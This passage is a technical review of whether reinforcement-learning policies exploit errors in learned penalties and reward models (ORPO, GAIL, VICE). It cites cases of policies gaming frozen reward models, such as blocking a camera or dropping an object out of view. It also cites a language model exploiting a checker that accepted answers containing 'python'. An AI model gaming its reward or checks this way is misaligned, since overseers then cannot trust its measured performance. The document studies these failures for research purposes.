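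Li and colleagues trained the policy with rewards from a classifier that was still learning, and then again with rewards from a frozen classifier taken from a fully trained model. The policy learned faster and reached higher accuracy with the frozen classifier. The researchers call these runs "reward hacking experiments", but they mean only that they replaced the learning classifier with a pretrained one, and no policy exploited its classifier.

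They also measured the noise. At four points in training, they compared the two classifiers' probabilities on 1,000 test images. The differences $\delta$ averaged close to zero and were nearly symmetric, except at the very beginning. Taking the logarithm of such a probability creates a bias of approximately

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]}{2p^2},$$

where $p$ is the correct probability. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the bias is −0.0015 at $p=0.9$ and −0.125 at $p=0.1$. The reward is therefore least reliable early on, when the policy has seen little of the digit.

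Li and colleagues replaced the logarithm of the probability with the probability minus 0.1, and set negative values to zero. This clipped linear reward gave the fastest learning and the highest accuracy in the digit task. Its advantage over the logarithmic reward was much larger in a navigation task with 128 possible labels, where probabilities are often tiny. Each result comes from three runs. When the classifier was frozen, the linear, logarithmic and simple right-or-wrong rewards all did about equally well, which is good evidence that the linear reward helps by reducing noise.

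Their linear reward corresponds to chi-squared and their logarithmic one to KL, so chi-squared is the less noisy choice in their setting, whereas in ORPO it is the noisier one. This is because their ratio is a probability divided by 0.1, which can't exceed 10, while ORPO's is the discriminator's odds, which have no upper limit. Suppose the correct probability is 0.9 and the discriminator outputs 0.85 or 0.95 equally often. The odds then average 12.3 instead of 9, while the logit averages 2.34 instead of 2.20. ORPO therefore can't get the same advantage just by choosing chi-squared.

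The experiment provides little evidence about exploitation. Its policy earns more when the classifier identifies the digit correctly, which is also what the classifier learns to do, whereas under ORPO the policy earns more when the discriminator fails to recognize it. The noise measurements also don't show whether errors last, because the average over 1,000 images could be zero even if the classifier made the same error on the same image throughout training.

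### Errors that last and errors that don't

Errors that change from batch to batch slow learning but largely cancel, while an error that stays in place keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. A simple calculation shows how much this matters for selection among noisy options. Let the logit errors for 1,000 equally good behaviors have a standard deviation of 1, and let some share of their variance persist while the rest is drawn anew at each of 250 updates, the length of a traffic run. Averaged over the run, the behavior that looks best has this error:

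| Share of the variance that persists | Logit too low by | True ratio compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 2.3 | 10 times |
| All | 3.2 | 25 times |

Even if only a small share of the error is persistent, that share accounts for most of the bias. With the chi-squared penalty, transient errors don't cancel completely, because exponentiation makes the estimated ratios too high on average. If the noise is stronger in states that the reference rarely visits, this overestimate could even discourage the policy from visiting them.

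*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of language models rewarded by automatic checkers, programs or models that mark each answer right or wrong. It concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the share of problems the model solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

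Random errors can still do serious damage. A different model collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares errors in individual answers with errors shared by a whole group of answers, both at a rate of 10%. The shared errors did less harm to the two models tested, although most results come from only one or two runs.

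To exploit a lasting error, a policy must also be able to reach it. A language model controls what it writes, including a trigger such as "python", but not which questions it gets. A policy under ORPO largely chooses which states it visits, so it has the control needed to exploit a lasting error. Unlike those checkers, however, ORPO's discriminator keeps learning, so a trigger as simple as "python" would probably not work for long. The errors most likely to last are those that retraining can't fix, such as errors caused by a clipping limit or by a network too small to make a needed distinction.

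Undertraining the discriminator can also make an error last. When Liu and colleagues trained it more thoroughly and left the rest of ORPO unchanged, the policy spent significantly less time in state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, so the lasting error had let the policy drift. It is less clear whether the policy exploited the error, because an undertrained discriminator weakens the penalty for every behavior, and the policy may have just followed the proxy reward.

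## Experiments in which a learned divergence restrains a separate reward

Estimator exploitation can only appear when a policy maximizes one reward while a learned estimate restrains it. The ORPO experiments include many such runs, and the restraint worked in most of those with a well-chosen penalty weight.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy reward in the four environments that need a discriminator, with five random seeds for every penalty weight. For comparison, they also trained policies under an ordinary penalty on action distributions, which needs no discriminator. At the best weight for each method, the median true rewards were:

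| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty (better of KL and chi-squared) | −1,290 | −12.20 | −73,400 | 6.33 |
| Learned KL penalty on state-action pairs | −1,250 | −11.73 | −48,900 | 6.86 |
| Learned chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 | 9.17 |
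| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 | 8.54 |

The learned chi-squared penalty beat the action penalty in every environment. In the glucose environment, the action penalty did not improve on the reference policy, while the learned penalty cut the health risk, as measured by the true reward, by about a third. The discriminator's errors therefore did not prevent the policy from improving on the reference.

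However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight using the true reward, and Liu and colleagues object that this reward is unknown during training in practice. A weight at which the policy exploited the discriminator would probably have scored badly and been left out of this table.

The glucose check mentioned earlier is the only direct comparison in either paper between the discriminator's output and the exact log ratio. The two agreed well, but Laidlaw and colleagues checked only one policy, compared states without actions and gave no error figure. Neither paper has such a plot for a run that went wrong, which is where exploitation would show.

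### Runs that broke down

In the traffic environment, policies trained with the best KL penalty on states alone had a median true reward of −1,340, with a standard deviation of 22,600 across the five seeds. A spread that large could come from four runs near −1,300 and one near −58,000, which is about what policies scored with no penalty, or from three runs near −1,300 and two near −47,000. In either case, the penalty seems to have failed to restrain at least one policy while restraining the others.

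The estimator may not be the cause, because the weight was close to the lowest that works. Multiplying it by 2.5 reduced the standard deviation to about 200. The effect of the action penalty changed just as abruptly. Its KL version had a median of −45,720 at one weight and −1,330 at 2.5 times that weight. Near such a threshold, small differences between runs can determine which policies park the car on the ramp. The recovery at a higher weight also shows that the discriminator didn't treat the parked car as normal, since a larger weight can't strengthen a penalty of zero.

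The pandemic results are harder to explain this way. With the KL penalty on state-action pairs, the standard deviation was 0.2 at a weight of 0.03, 14.3 at 0.06 and 0.4 at 0.12. At least one of the five runs must have collapsed at 0.06, even though half that weight had restrained all five. With the KL penalty on actions, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.14 at weights of 0.03 or more.

The low clipping limit in that environment may be one cause. If the limit applies after the penalty is multiplied by its weight, a penalty with a weight of 0.06 stops rising at a density ratio of about 5. But with a weight of 0.12, the penalty would stop rising at an even lower ratio, and no run failed at that weight.

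One bad run in five is weak evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues also saw one of five seeds collapse under the KL penalty in their language-model experiment, which needs no discriminator. That policy's responses beat the reference model's in only 12% of a judge model's comparisons, against a median of 51.5%.

ORPO's largest chi-squared weight λ provides a sharper test, because it equaled one standard deviation of the proxy reward in every environment. The proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, can't exceed the square root of the true chi-squared divergence. At this weight, the correct penalty therefore cancels at least the whole gain, and no policy can score higher than the reference after the penalty. With exact ratios and perfect optimization, the policy should have stayed at the reference, except in the unlikely case that the gain exactly equaled its limit.

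In the pandemic environment, the policy stayed roughly at the reference policy, with a true reward of −12.20. In the glucose environment, the median true reward fell to −113,300, far below the reference policy's −72,600, so the policy had certainly moved away from it. The chi-squared action penalty at its heaviest weight gave a true reward of −74,800.

The penalty thus failed to restrain the policy in glucose at the weight where it should have been strictest. Noise explains this at least as well as exploitation, because a large λ also multiplies the discriminator's errors. Near the reference policy, the correct penalty is almost zero, so those errors make up most of the training signal.

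### Training the discriminator for longer

Liu and colleagues changed the estimator directly by training policies with both the original ORPO code and ORPO∗, which has the same settings but trains the discriminator much longer in each iteration. If the original discriminator underestimated the penalty, ORPO∗ should keep the policy closer to the reference.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato grid world |
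|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79,700 | 5.96 |
| True reward, ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49,700 | 9.10 |
| True reward, ORPO∗ | −799 | −11.06 | −48,300 | 7.96 |
| Proxy gain over the reference, ORPO | 68.3 | 1.40 | 50.2 | 2.73 |
| Proxy gain over the reference, ORPO∗ | 27.0 | 0.95 | 58.2 | 1.59 |

(The reference policy's traffic score differs greatly between the two papers, so comparisons are safe only within each.)

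In three of the four environments, the policy gained less proxy reward when the discriminator was better trained, as expected if the original penalty had been too low. But true reward also fell in the traffic and tomato environments, so the extra freedom the policy had under the weaker discriminator had been useful there.

Pandemic comes closest to a case of harm from a weak estimator. Its proxy reward omits the political cost of lockdown decisions. Under the original code, the policy raised the proxy reward, but its true reward fell below the reference policy's. This meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. Under ORPO∗, the proxy and true rewards were equal, so the policy incurred no political cost.

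The choice of weight may explain part of the difference. In a separate sweep over nine weights, the original code scored between −12.49 and −11.45. Laidlaw and colleagues had reached −11.17 with a much smaller weight than any of these.

#### How much the policies drifted

Under ORPO∗, the share of time spent in state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits fell from 0.000382 to 0.000184 in the traffic environment and from 0.00025 to 0.000031 in the tomato environment. Liu and colleagues found no such pairs in the pandemic or glucose environments, and suspect that their discriminator may have missed rare events.

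The traffic figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the discriminator's training as well as on the policy. States in the traffic environment are continuous, so it is impossible to list those the reference policy never enters. Liu and colleagues instead counted a pair as unseen when the discriminator's output was infinite or diverged numerically. If that output is the exponentiated logit in 32-bit arithmetic, it overflows once the logit passes about 88, a far more extreme estimate than a few hundred trajectories could support.

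The halving between the two versions of the algorithm could also easily come from the kind of variation seen among runs of the original code. In the traffic sweep, lowering the penalty weight by 4%, from 0.000191 to 0.000183, raised the unseen share twelvefold, from 0.0004 to 0.0049.

The tomato measurement, which shows an eightfold drop, is cleaner because the grid world is small enough to count visits directly. However, the paper's table of discriminator settings omits tomato, so it is unclear how much longer ORPO∗ trained there.

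In the tomato runs by Liu and colleagues, the original ORPO scored below 1 at every weight from 0.021 to 0.05, although Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.61 at 0.025 and 7.99 at 0.05. Neither paper explains this gap, which is much larger than the difference between ORPO and ORPO∗.

#### What the losses mean

An undertrained discriminator or two nearly identical policies could explain the flat loss in the original traffic runs, but neither explanation fits by itself. ORPO raised the true reward by a third compared with the reference, so the two policies can't have been nearly identical. But with no penalty, policies in this environment park the car on the ramp, so even the poorly trained discriminator must have supplied a penalty that worked.

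This is plausible because ORPO divides by the square root of the estimated divergence, which partly cancels such an error. If the values of $e^{\hat d}-1$ are a hundredth of the correct size, the penalty is still a tenth of the correct size. An engineer who tunes λ by results can then compensate for the remaining error without knowing that the estimate is too low.

The loss of 0.2 under longer training is also ambiguous, because Liu and colleagues measured it on the batch used to train the network. The network may have learned how the policies differ, or it may have memorized which trajectories came from which policy. The loss at the first iteration could settle this, because the policy is still a copy of the reference then and no classifier can get a loss below 1.39 on fresh data.

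If the loss fell below 0.2 in the first iteration, the discriminator was memorizing. If later iterations also began at 1.4, either the code reset the discriminator each time or what it learned from one batch didn't carry over to the next.

Memorization would change how to interpret the ORPO∗ results, because it could also reduce the proxy gain by raising the penalty on everything the policy did, without making the estimate more accurate. Computing the loss on trajectories held out of training would distinguish memorization from a more accurate estimate.

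Better discriminator training didn't improve robustness in every environment either. Liu and colleagues tested the trained policies on many alternative reward functions, each correlated with the proxy to a chosen degree. In traffic and pandemic, ORPO∗'s returns varied less than ORPO's. In tomato, ORPO∗ had a lower average return than ORPO at every correlation they tried.

### A penalty derived from the worst possible reward

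Liu and colleagues' main proposal changes the objective as well as the discriminator's training. It trains the policy to maximize its return under the worst reward function that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy, rather than under the proxy itself. This is a max-min problem, in which an adversary picks the reward after seeing the policy.

No second network has to play the adversary, because its best choice has a formula. Let $\tilde Z$ be the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every true reward with correlation $r$, rescaled in the same way, can be written as

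$$Z=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W,$$

where $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $\tilde Z$. The density ratio splits similarly:

$$\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}-1=g\tilde Z+V.$$

Here $g$ is the policy's proxy gain, and $V$ is the part of its drift that the proxy reward doesn't account for. $V$ has variance $\chi^2-g^2$. The gain in true reward is the average of $Z$ times the left-hand side under the reference policy, or $rg+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[VW]$. The adversary makes this as small as possible by choosing $W$ proportional to $-V$, which gives

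$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

This is the sharper bound from earlier, now used as the training objective. The worst reward is lowest where the policy has drifted most without the proxy's support. After division by $r$, the altered reward for each step is

$$\tilde Z-\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}}\Big(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}-g\tilde Z\Big).$$

The max-min method still needs an estimate of the density ratio, so a discriminator's errors affect it much as they affect ORPO. It also adds a weak point because it divides by $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$, where $g$ is the gain. If the gain is 2 and the true chi-squared is 25, the correct divisor is $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6. Estimating chi-squared as 4 would make the divisor zero.

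The resulting policies had true rewards of −750 in traffic, −11.01 in pandemic, −48,200 in glucose and 8.24 in tomato, about the same as ORPO∗. In traffic, the max-min policy never entered a pair counted as unseen, although its proxy gain was higher than ORPO's. This is promising because it suggests less drift for the same gain.

However, the max-min penalty is also heavier than ORPO's. In these units, ORPO's weight is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and the max-min weight is larger by a factor of $1/r$. At the $r$ of 0.3 that Liu and colleagues chose for traffic, it is 3.3 times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new objective from that of the added weight. In a language-model test that needed no discriminator, ORPO had a higher true reward than the max-min method (16.51 against 16.32), and both did better than a reward-model ensemble.

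#### The worst-case figures

Liu and colleagues stress max-min's advantage in worst-case return. In traffic, this was −268 standard deviations for max-min, −13,500 for ORPO∗ and −19,600 for ORPO. The comparison favors max-min by design, because max-min was trained on worst-case return and Liu and colleagues chose the $r$ that gave it the best worst-case return. In continuous environments, calculating worst-case return also relies on a discriminator.

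The figures are also inconsistent. For the traffic policy trained at $r=0.3$, the paper gives worst-case returns at four values of $r$. Solving the formula for the square root of the chi-squared divergence gives about 2,800 at $r=0.1$, 280 at 0.3, 97 at 0.5 and 58 at 0.9, but these values should be equal because the policy is the same. Either the evaluation departed from the formula or the estimates are wrong by a large factor. In both cases, the traffic figures can't show how far any of these policies had drifted.

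#### A heavier penalty that restrained less

The sweep over $r$ repeats the pattern seen in ORPO's glucose runs. A smaller $r$ means a heavier penalty, yet the policies with the heaviest penalties did worst:

| $r$ | Weight of the penalty | True reward, glucose | True reward, pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | −169,300 | −18.48 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | −118,300 | −19.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | −125,100 | −13.75 |
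| 0.7 | 1.0 | −51,700 | −11.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −48,200 | −11.05 |
| Reference policy | | −79,700 | −12.01 |

At $r=0.1$, a policy can beat the reference on the correct objective only if the drift that the proxy doesn't explain is less than about a tenth of its proxy gain. Few policies could meet this condition, so the policy should have stayed almost where it started. Instead, the true reward fell in the glucose experiment, where health risk more than doubled.

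Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at small $r$ to overly conservative training, but a policy that was only too cautious would stay near the reference policy and earn about the same reward.

The worst-case returns suggest that these policies did not find places where the penalty was too low. In glucose, the worst-case return was −318 at $r=0.1$ and −1.7 at $r=0.9$, so the estimated divergence at $r=0.1$ was very large. A policy that had exploited its estimator would have ended where the estimate was small.

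This argument assumes that the evaluation used the same discriminator as training, or an equally good one. If a new and better discriminator produced the −318 and the old one had given a low penalty, the difference would be evidence of exploitation. The tables contain only the evaluation figures, so they don't show whether this happened.

In Tomato, the max-min algorithm counts visits instead of using a discriminator. The policies still failed at four of the nine values of $r$, with true rewards between 0.13 and 1.02, compared with 5.96 for the reference. Counting also has sampling errors, but a neural estimator can't have caused these failures. Their cause is unknown, and it may also explain some of the collapses in the other environments.

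#### Restricting the adversary to known features

A variant of the method limits the adversary to weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The reward then has a few adjustable weights instead of a separate penalty for each state, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit an error in any one state.

The variant trains its discriminator with the ratio inverted, and uses it to reweight the optimized policy's samples so that they stand in for the reference policy's. The reweighting fails for states that the optimized policy has stopped visiting, because there are no samples to reweight. In traffic, the variant scored −675 with no unseen pairs. In pandemic, it scored −9.90, the best result of any method in that paper. Liu and colleagues left the variant out in glucose and tomato, partly because it requires the designers to know the relevant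 features.

### Learned divergences in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data without letting it act in the environment. The policy has to stay close to the behavior in the data because there is no way to observe the results of other behavior. Researchers in this field were comparing learned penalties well before ORPO.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) introduced a framework called BRAC and used it to compare several divergences between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. For some of these divergences, a critic trained alongside the policy estimated the divergence from samples. On simulated robot tasks, no divergence was consistently better than the others. If policies regularly exploited such critics, the versions with a critic would probably have done worse.

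This is only indirect evidence about ORPO. BRAC compares actions within a given state, so its critics don't have to estimate how often the policy reaches that state. The offline policy also relies on a second learned network, which predicts future reward and tends to overrate actions missing from the data. When an offline policy fails, we can't tell from the final score which of the two networks it exploited.

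Later work moved closer to ORPO's problem. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalized the distance between the recorded data and the distribution of state-action pairs that the policy would visit in the long run. Since the policy can't act in the real environment during training, they trained a model of the environment to simulate where it would go. The method was competitive on standard tests. But the estimated distance also depends on the simulated environment, which gives the policy another set of errors to exploit.

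Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the two fields also face different problems. Offline learning lacks data about parts of the environment, while in their own setting the reward is wrong. They left the use of offline methods against reward hacking to future work.

### The measurement that is missing

None of these experiments tracks the gap between the estimated and true divergence as a policy trains, which is needed to answer the question. ORPO already computes the estimate in every iteration. Estimating the gap would also require saving the policy at intervals, collecting new trajectories from it and from the reference, training a stronger classifier on some of them, and checking that classifier on the rest. If the original estimate fell increasingly far below the new one during training, the policy would be drifting more than its penalty reflected.

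A growing gap wouldn't be enough to establish exploitation, because an undertrained discriminator understates every large distance. The test therefore needs a second group of policies, such as ones trained with an action penalty, that are equally far from the reference but were never trained against this discriminator. If the discriminator understated the distance much more for the policy trained against it than for this second group, optimization must have exploited the discriminator's errors.

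The tomato grid world would be the easiest place to start. Its occupancy measures can be calculated or counted, so one could train the same policy once with exact ratios and once with a discriminator's estimates, then compare the drift and true reward of the two runs. Liu and colleagues already count visits there, but they don't compare the counts with a discriminator's estimates.

A check by people would avoid density ratios. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes an algorithm that shows people pairs of trajectories drawn from the optimized policy and a reference policy, and asks which of each pair is better. It uses the answers to correct the proxy reward, mainly where that reward was too high. Such comparisons could catch a parked car that a discriminator had missed, but they wouldn't measure how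 far the policy had drifted, and they would miss drift that looked harmless.

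## Evidence from adversarial imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, the policy's only reward comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish its behavior from an expert's demonstrations, so the expert takes the place of the reference policy. Researchers usually test the method on tasks with a known score, which they hide during training and use afterwards to grade the policy. Policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same score, so if the discriminator rates a policy as a close match to the expert but the policy scores much worse, the discriminator's estimate must be wrong.

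### A reward made only of an estimate

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* introduced GAIL, the standard version of the method. Each iteration runs the current policy, gives the discriminator one gradient step on the new trajectories and the demonstrations, and then updates the policy with an algorithm that limits how much its action distributions can change. On nine simulated control tasks, the policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, they matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data tested, while policies trained to copy the recorded actions directly never exceeded 60% of its performance. Policies that regularly exploited errors in their discriminators couldn't have scored this well.

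Adversarial imitation learning is still in use. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) treat adversarial methods inspired by GAIL as one of two main ways to learn from recorded states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes occupancy matching as a constraint on where the policy goes. ORPO's penalty has the same purpose. GAIL and ORPO both estimate a density ratio with a classifier that they keep retraining on the policy's behavior.

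Imitation learning puts different pressure on the estimate than ORPO does. With an exact discriminator, an imitation policy does best by behaving like the expert. Under ORPO, the proxy reward favors certain states, and errors in the penalty matter most there. Imitation experiments may therefore understate how strongly a policy under ORPO would exploit errors in its discriminator.

The imitation learning results probably overstate other problems for ORPO. An imitation learner has a fixed set of demonstrations, often between 10 and 200 trajectories, which the discriminator can memorize, whereas ORPO collects new data from the reference policy in every iteration. An imitation learner also usually starts with random behavior that is far from the expert's, while ORPO can start from a copy of the reference policy.

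Another difference is that a flat estimate stops an imitation policy from improving, while a policy under ORPO keeps optimizing the proxy reward.

### Policies trained against a frozen model

The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from a related method, in which a network learns the reward from comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine video games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. In most runs the annotator was a program that used the game's true score. The policy and the reward model trained together, with up to 6,800 comparisons per run.

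The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new policy against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed. Freezing the reward model didn't significantly improve the results in any of the nine games.

Unlike the ORPO experiments, this experiment recorded both the estimate and the true value throughout training. There is only one run per game, but the two curves move in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by noise. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When the reward model kept learning, policies sometimes still exploited it for a while, with the score dropping as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

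In their setup, correction depended on an annotator noticing and labeling the bad behavior. A discriminator can be trained without an annotator because each sample is labeled by the policy that produced it. That should make correction faster and cheaper. However, the label only identifies the behavior as the learned policy's, and the discriminator must still be able to distinguish it from the expert's.

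*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) shows policies exploiting frozen reward models. Xu and Denil trained the models on camera images labeled with the true reward, taken from an expert policy at various stages of its training. A simulated walker held a walking pose without moving and still got a high predicted reward. A robot arm meant to lift an object dropped it once the gripper was outside the camera's view. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The last two policies produced images unlike the training data, and the model's reward predictions for those images were far too high.

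#### Classifiers of success

Two other papers are often cited for the same point, but their evidence is less direct. Both use a classifier that estimates whether an image or state represents success at a task. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, compared a classifier trained once, on examples of success and states from a random policy, with their method VICE, which keeps adding the current policy's states as negative examples. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, for the version of each task in which the policy should be at the goal at every step:

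| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 meters from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the frozen classifier. When it only had to reach the goal once, it finished 3.93 meters away on average, farther than it started. It may have walked to a place that the classifier misclassified as the goal, or it may have wandered. We can't tell which from the distances alone.

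Policies trained on the true success signal (last column) also did worse than VICE in two of the three tasks, even though that signal had no classifier errors to exploit. The signal was 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere, so a policy far from the goal got no guidance. Some of VICE's advantage must therefore come from a reward that rises gradually as the policy approaches the goal.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, repeated the comparison on a real robot arm, with 80 photographs of success for each task. They added a method that occasionally asks a person whether a state counts as success. The success rates over 10 trials were:

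| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Singh and colleagues attribute the results in the first column to exploitation. They argue that a policy seeks out states with high predicted success, so the harmful errors are false positives. This is plausible, but in their simulated door-opening task, nearly every run that used the true success signal also failed. The zeros in the first column could therefore reflect exploitation, too little guidance, or both.

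The second column is relevant to ORPO. VICE treated every state the policy visited as a negative example, but the robot still never got the mug onto the coaster. Continually retraining on the policy's own behavior was therefore not enough in that task, although the failure could have come from a weak signal rather than false positives.

### Discriminators that separate the data too easily

A discriminator can also be too accurate to provide a useful reward. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) points out that telling a robot's states from goal states is easier than reaching the goal, especially early in training. A very accurate discriminator then gives almost the same low reward to everything the robot does. GAIL's reward also saturates far from the expert, even with a perfect discriminator.

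Xu and Denil trained GAIL on camera images of a robot arm lifting an object and found direct evidence that the discriminator had memorized its demonstrations. It always recognized the demonstrations it had trained on, but as training went on it increasingly rejected others from the same expert that had been set aside. So even a perfect imitator would have received a low reward. In this case the estimated distance was too high, which gave the policy a weak signal and no error it could exploit.

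#### Treating the policy's data as unlabeled

Xu and Denil attribute the problem to how GAIL labels everything the policy does as negative, even after the policy has learned to do the task. To keep distinguishing the policy's data from the expert's, the discriminator then has to rely on details unrelated to success. Xu and Denil propose treating the policy's data as an unlabeled mixture in which some share $\eta$ is successful.

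The expected loss on the failures, which nobody has labeled, can be obtained by subtraction. It is the loss from calling the whole mixture failures, minus $\eta$ times the loss from calling the demonstrations failures. With the logistic loss and unlimited data, the best discriminator then gives a state a probability of success of

$$\min\Big(1,\;\eta\,\frac{\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\mu_\pi}\Big).$$

This discriminator still estimates a density ratio, except in regions the expert visits so much more often than the policy that the probability reaches 1. With finite data, the subtraction can make the estimated loss negative, although the true loss can't be. Xu and Denil use a correction that stops training from exploiting this error.

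In five runs per task, the new version learned to lift an object faster than GAIL and came close to the expert's performance. It also did much better at stacking, where GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The new version continued to recognize the demonstrations that Xu and Denil had held out.

The method depends on $\eta$, which was tuned according to how well the policy performed. If $\eta$ was too low, the discriminator classified everything as a failure. If it was too high, the discriminator classified everything as a success. The second error would be dangerous in a penalty because drift would be classified as normal.

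#### A discriminator beside a separate reward

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to ORPO than imitation does. Xu and Denil kept the learned reward model that policies had exploited and added a discriminator to detect unfamiliar states. Its positive examples were the images used to train the reward model, and its other data came from the policy. Where the discriminator's output fell below 0.5, the policy got no reward:

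$$\hat r(s)=\begin{cases}r_\phi(s)&\text{if }D(s)>0.5\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the lifting task, the reward model alone predicted far too much reward, and adding an ordinary discriminator made the prediction far too low. The policies trained in these two ways performed about equally poorly, so the final score couldn't be used to tell which error had occurred. With a discriminator that treated the policy's data as unlabeled, the prediction errors were smallest and the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

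A learned restraint thus kept working even though the policy was maximizing a separate, flawed reward. It may have helped that this restraint removes the reward instead of subtracting a penalty. When predicted rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible reward, so the restraint doesn't need to treat very unfamiliar states more harshly than slightly unfamiliar ones. A large proxy reward can outweigh a capped penalty, but multiplying by zero cancels a reward of any size. The policy could still exploit states that the discriminator wrongly accepts as familiar.

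### Features that have nothing to do with the task

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied what discriminators rely on when images of the policy and the expert differ in ways irrelevant to the task. At first, the robot's clumsy movements are enough to identify it. As its behavior approaches the expert's, movement becomes less informative, and the discriminator relies more on details such as the starting positions of objects. The reward then stops reflecting how well the robot does the task, and performance declines.

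The researchers tested this with simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. Ordinary GAIL failed in the main comparison of four tasks, even though the researchers had not deliberately introduced any irrelevant differences. In a separate comparison, GAIL lifted a block satisfactorily but failed when two other blocks were on the table.

Their remedy uses images that contain no information about behavior, such as the first frames of each episode. If the discriminator identifies the source of more than half of these images, it must be using irrelevant features. Training then reverses the loss on those images to make the discriminator unlearn those features. With this change and a rule for ending episodes early, the policies reached expert level on all four tasks. When the researchers gave the expert's gripper a different color, the policy still learned to lift the block, while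 GAIL with the early-ending rule did worse than before.

#### Which of these errors a policy can exploit

A policy can exploit an irrelevant feature only if it can control that feature. A feature it can't control, such as the color of its gripper, lowers the reward for everything the policy does and weakens the signal. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) argues that reliance on irrelevant features may lead a policy to converge on states that don't represent meaningful behavior. The policy in the stacking task controlled an irrelevant feature by blocking a camera, although it was optimized against a frozen reward model and not a discriminator.

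A feature the policy can't control could still weaken a penalty used alongside a proxy reward. Suppose the gripper's color adds 5 to the discriminator's logit for every image from the optimized policy. A KL penalty would then be too high by 5λ everywhere, which by itself doesn't change how behaviors compare. But the logistic loss is nearly flat at such high logits, so the discriminator would learn very slowly to distinguish the policy's behaviors from one another. The proxy reward would then determine which behaviors are favored, so the penalty could fail to restrain the policy despite being far too high on average.

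This is unlikely when both batches come from the same simulator, as in ORPO. The risk is more serious if the reference consists of recordings, such as footage of human drivers, that look different from the simulator.

The early-termination rule ends an episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row, so that successful behavior rarely appears among the negative examples. But any state that a policy exploits would also have a high score, so the rule would exclude from the training data many of the examples that the discriminator needs to correct its error.

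### Rewards that favor long or short episodes

Some failures in imitation learning happen even when the density ratio is exact. They come from the formula that converts the ratio into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare several such formulas. In the table, $d$ is the log density ratio, the policy over the expert, so a positive $d$ means that the policy goes somewhere more often than the expert does:

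| Method | Reward | Ratio 0.37 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2.7 | Ratio 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| AIRL | $-d$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
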